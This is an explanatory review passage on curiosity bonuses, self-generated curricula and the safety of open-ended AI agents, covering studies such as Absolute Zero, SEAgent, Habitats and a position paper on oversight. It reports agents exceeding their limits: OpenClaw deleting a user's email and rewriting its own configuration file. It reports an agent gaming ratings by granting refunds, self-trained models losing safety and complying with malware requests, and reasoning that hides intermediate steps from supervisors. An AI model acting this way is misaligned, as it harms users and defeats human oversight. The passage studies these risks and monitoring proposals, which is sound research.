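Curiosity bonuses have already been used to train language models, though so far in safer settings than email. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) added one in *CDE* while training a model to solve maths problems. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program gives an extrinsic reward based on whether the answer is correct. Models trained on this reward alone often settle too early on a few kinds of solution.

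Dai and colleagues first tried visit counts. They turned each solution into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells and counted the solutions in each cell. Most solutions fell into the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another. They then based the bonus on how unlikely the model itself found its solution:

B = −(1/T)·Σ log π(oₜ | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

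Here q is the question, oₜ is the t-th of the solution's T tokens, and π is the probability that the model gave that token. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, B is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.69. The total reward is

r + ω·min(|r|/κ, α·B)

where r is the reward for correctness, α scales the bonus, ω is a weight that can shrink during training, and κ limits the bonus to a fraction of r. The table shows the totals if a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, κ is 3, and α and ω are 1.

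| Answer | B | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and familiar | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Correct and surprising | 0.69 | 1.33 |
| Wrong and familiar | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Wrong and surprising | 0.69 | −0.67 |

The model gains most from surprising correct answers and loses most from confident mistakes. The limit also prevents surprise from turning a penalty into a reward, as it could for the robot at the ledge. In this example, if a designer set r to −1 for a harmful action, curiosity could cancel at most a third of the penalty.

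This protection can fail under one of the two training algorithms that Dai and colleagues used, which compares several answers to the same question and makes the above-average ones more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, a total of −0.67 is above average, so the surprising wrong answer becomes more likely. In the same way, if every attempt at some task did harm, training would make the least familiar kind of harm more likely.

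With this algorithm, the bonus raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 48.2% to 50.6% on four sets of maths problems. With the other algorithm, Dai and colleagues trained 16 predictors of the final reward and based the bonus on how much the predictors disagreed. The average score rose from 46.5% to 48.6%.

The first bonus helped only if it decreased during training. A constant bonus left the average at 48.2%. The best schedule kept the bonus high at first, then removed it abruptly. A bonus that ends before deployment can't reward the finished agent for trying unfamiliar actions, although any habits the agent formed during training may remain.

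The bonus also kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, a gap that gradually disappeared during ordinary training. An agent that asks for help when it is unsure needs this gap. But the model in this experiment only answered maths questions, without tools, and nothing it wrote could do any damage.

### Models that set their own problems

In Dai and colleagues' experiment, people still supplied the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model both invents and solves the problems, which makes it an autotelic agent. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output, and the model must work out one of these from the other two. Running the program in Python shows whether the answer is right.

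The model earns an intrinsic reward for inventing problems of suitable difficulty. If it solves a share s of its attempts at a problem, the reward for proposing that problem is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The reward is 0.875 for a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts and 0.125 for one that it solves seven times in eight. The teacher in AMIGO also favoured goals that were difficult but possible. Like the jungle wood in Minecraft, a program with random outputs could still seem suitably difficult after the model had nothing left to learn from it. Zhao and colleagues run each program twice and reject it if the outputs differ, which keeps most programs with random outputs out of the curriculum.

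Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and maths tests. The final score was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion.

Most of the improvement occurred even without the reward for proposing problems. In a separate test, the general version of the 7-billion-parameter model started with an average of 39.8. It reached 45.4 when the researchers only prompted it for problems and trained it to solve them, and 46.8 when they also rewarded it for good proposals.

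Zhao and colleagues reject any program that uses a blocklisted software package that could damage the system. A blocklist is practical here because the model's only tool runs short Python programs. It protects the computer but doesn't control what tendencies the model develops. In a version based on another model, Llama-3.1-8B, they found several worrying passages of reasoning, including one that described the aim as to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this the "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need human oversight. These passages are strange text rather than harmful actions, though, and a few examples can't show that the self-set problems caused them.

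### What self-training does to caution

Shao and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they tested the released Absolute Zero models and the models those were trained from on the same harmful requests. Every model responded less safely after self-training. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. Further safety training raised the rate of safe responses in one 7-billion-parameter model from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its rate before self-training.

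Safety fell even when the self-generated problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. A designer who checked each problem for dangers, like the stairs goal in the earlier example, would have found nothing to delete. These comparisons show that a curriculum of harmless tasks can produce a less safe agent, but they don't show whether self-set problems reduce safety more than the same amount of training on problems chosen by people.

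The researchers found a similar decline in SEAgent, which operates a computer through its ordinary screen interface. A separate program sets it increasingly difficult tasks based on what it can already do. After training, SEAgent was less safe in most risk categories on a set of 140 test cases. It carried out harmful instructions and clicked on phishing websites, both of which it had avoided before training.

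One plausible explanation is that the agent forgot what it didn't practise in its curriculum, as Kanitscheider and colleagues' Minecraft agent forgot how to mine. If so, it might help to mix phishing sites and harmful requests into the practice tasks throughout training, as Colas and colleagues' robot arm kept testing itself on goals it had mastered. Shao and colleagues tried to repair the Absolute Zero model only after self-training had ended.

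An agent's behavior can keep changing after training stops. Another agent in the same study kept notes on its past coding work and read them before new tasks. After three rounds of note-taking, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious software, down from 99.4%, although its neural network hadn't changed. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

The change can also be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60, its safety had collapsed because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. CISR guarantees safety after training only if the policy is fixed. The policy of an agent like this one includes its notes, so a designer would have to freeze or check them too.

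### Language models that write goals for other agents

*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) describes a system developed at Google DeepMind in which language models write rewards as computer programs. But the agents that learn from these rewards are simple controllers in simulations, and they learn only from the rewards, with no curiosity bonus. OMNI instead used a language model to judge which tasks were interesting.

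Habitats keeps a population of rewards, each paired with a policy trained to earn it, and scores every policy under every reward. It keeps a pair only if the policy earns more of its own reward than any other policy does, and more than random actions do. For example, if a policy trained to leap runs faster than the policy trained to run, Habitats removes the running reward and its policy.

A language model called the Planner then reviews the scores and the variety among the policies. For each new reward, it chooses zero to three surviving rewards as parents and describes in words what the new reward should encourage. A second language model, the Mutator, turns the description into code. New policies train on the new rewards, and the cycle repeats.

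Bolouri and colleagues ran the system three times in each of four simulations: a card game, a pole on a cart, a hopping robot and a running "cheetah". They compared it with a version without the Planner and a version that wrote each new reward independently of the earlier ones. In the table, quality measures, from 0 to 1, how well policies earn their own rewards. Diversity is 0 if all policies have the same pattern of scores across the rewards.

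| How the system created new rewards | Final quality | Final diversity | Win rate on new card tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and Mutator | 0.8533 | 0.3825 | 62% |
| Mutator only | 0.8222 | 0.2180 | 53% |
| Independently | 0.7471 | 0.1552 | 47% |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because each method's diversity score depends on rewards the method itself invented. A new controller learned to switch among 15 finished policies on ten tasks not used in the search. After 10,000 episodes, the controller using Habitats policies won 62% of comparisons with policies trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 episodes. The test covered only the card game, with three runs per method. Bolouri and colleagues don't claim that the system is open-ended without limit, because its simulations and number of generations are bounded.

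The survival rule has no term for harm, so a reward for knocking over furniture would survive if a policy could learn it and no other policy did it better. A person or program could reject dangerous goals before training, because the Habitats Planner first states each goal in ordinary language. For example, the cheetah learned to run backwards after one instruction asked for a "High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop". Habitats itself checks only that the code is valid and runs. A reviewer would also have to notice what a reward leaves out, as with Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues' formulas for sorting apples.

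Reviewing may become harder as language models improve. In the card game, the strongest of three language models raised final diversity to about 0.80, at least 62% higher than with either of the others. Bolouri and colleagues recommend that any use outside simulations include restricted permissions, independent evaluation, human approval and a reliable way to halt the system and undo changes.

### Tightening a limit on length

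The staged constraints described earlier have a counterpart for language models, but it limits how much the models write rather than how much harm they do. Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, trained agents that must satisfy a constraint on every attempt, not just on average. In their language-model experiments, the constraint limits the number of tokens the model uses to solve a maths problem. These models, like their navigation agents, learned from task rewards without a curiosity bonus.

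An attempt earns its task reward R only if its cost C is within the current limit α:

reward = R if C ≤ α, and 0 otherwise

If the limit is very strict at the start, almost every attempt earns 0 and the agent has little to learn from. The curriculum therefore uses the limit closest to the final one at which the agent still earns an average reward of at least β. Suppose the final limit is 30 tokens and β is 0.3. The agent makes ten attempts at a problem, and the six correct ones use 40, 60, 90, 120, 150 and 200 tokens. The limit becomes 90, because three of the ten attempts earn a reward of 1 at that limit. Once the three shortest correct attempts use 25, 35 and 50 tokens, the limit falls to 50.

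The method worked well for shortening answers. When given a test question about the price of a $100 dog grooming after a 30% discount, the original model explained its calculation in full sentences. After 400,000 training episodes, it wrote only "100*.7=70" and the answer.

This curriculum would have two weaknesses if C measured harm. If C counted files deleted by mistake, an attempt that deleted 90 of them would still earn a reward under the first limit in the example. That may be acceptable in a sandbox but not on someone's computer. Also, an attempt over the limit earns 0, the same as a harmless failure, so the agent has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Simmer avoids the first problem by starting with a small safety budget.

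Shorter reasoning could make an agent harder to supervise, because a person who checks the reasoning to find out what the agent intends to do would have less to read. Tzannetos and colleagues observe that their models learned to carry out intermediate steps without writing them down.

### The case for putting safety first

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that open-ended agents need their own safety methods before anyone deploys them widely. Their position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is mostly argument, supported by reported incidents and earlier research rather than new experiments.

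Its claim about control extends the earlier argument that creativity and control conflict. An open-ended agent changes both its own skills and its surroundings, so guidance that worked at first may stop working, and people have to keep revising it. Its claim about alignment is that such an agent has no fixed objective to compare with what people want. The agent's values depend on what the whole process keeps and builds on, and components that each behave well may still cause harm together.

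Sheth and colleagues therefore think that safety approvals expire. As a system's outputs become less familiar, the harm that observers expect from them may rise above the level they will accept. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent, for example, would have passed a test at round 50 and failed the same test at round 60.

The formula describes this kind of failure but doesn't show how likely it is. Unpredictability follows from their definition of open-endedness, which requires that an observer who stops learning will always meet later products that are harder to predict. But the definition doesn't imply harm, since a program that invented new chess puzzles forever could meet it without hurting anyone. The definition also requires that observers who keep watching get better at predicting the system, so people who keep up with an agent can predict it better than the argument about unpredictability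 suggests.

Sheth and colleagues cite two reported cases from 2026 in which an agent called OpenClaw took unauthorised actions on real systems. In one, it deleted email from a user's inbox after losing an earlier instruction to ask for confirmation, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In the other, it had been adding instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. These cases support the warning about control, since safeguards disappeared or changed while the agent was running. They are weaker evidence about open-ended exploration, because Sheth and colleagues describe such agents as precursors and attribute the first case to a lost instruction, not to a search for novelty.

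They also claim that no system can maximize speed, novelty and safety at once, and that improving any two necessarily worsens the third. Their example is OpenClaw's library of add-on skills, which grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days of launch, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that the library grew faster than people could secure it, but not that the trade-off was unavoidable. A better detector of malicious code could have made the skills safer without making them fewer or less novel.

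#### What they propose

Sheth and colleagues offer research directions rather than finished methods. They suggest that oversight should continue for as long as the system runs, with automatic monitors that use little compute checking everything and passing suspicious cases to people or more capable systems. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the others. People then have about 1,009 cases to review instead of 100,000, but one harmful action a day still gets through. This may be tolerable in a sandbox. The agent would have to wait for approval before taking actions that nobody can undo, and the monitor would have to miss far fewer of the harmful ones. Sheth and colleagues also recommend limiting actions with serious consequences while oversight methods are immature.

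Another proposal is to let the agent explore only within a small distance of behaviour that people know to be safe. This resembles the methods that keep robots near familiar situations, but it needs a measure of distance that reflects danger. In Dai and colleagues' failed attempt to use visit counts, very different lines of reasoning ended up in the same cells, which suggests that such a measure is difficult to build for text. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could judge novelty and risk instead, but this would depend on how well those models recognise dangers that are new to them too.

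They also propose limits on how much the system's products may change from one step to the next, rules that always apply, and safety training that continues as the agent changes. Tests should get harder as the agent becomes more capable, and governments should require audits of sufficiently capable systems. The limit on change is the closest to a designed curriculum, because it controls how fast new things appear without prescribing them. It gives people time to inspect each step, but many small, acceptable changes can still add up to a dangerous one.

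Some researchers hope that groups of open-ended agents will learn to cooperate without outside control, but Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in controlled experiments may not last in longer, less restricted ones. They agree with others that open-ended search can make AI systems safer by finding their weaknesses, but add that the same search can produce failures that are harder to predict.

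The most difficult objection is that safeguards for such systems may fail or remove what makes the systems useful. Sheth and colleagues answer that they don't want to restrict development broadly, and that studying the risks early can prevent both harmful failures and excessive regulation later. This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that the research will produce safeguards that work. If the research doesn't produce them, their position implies that people shouldn't deploy these agents where a failure could be severe or irreversible.
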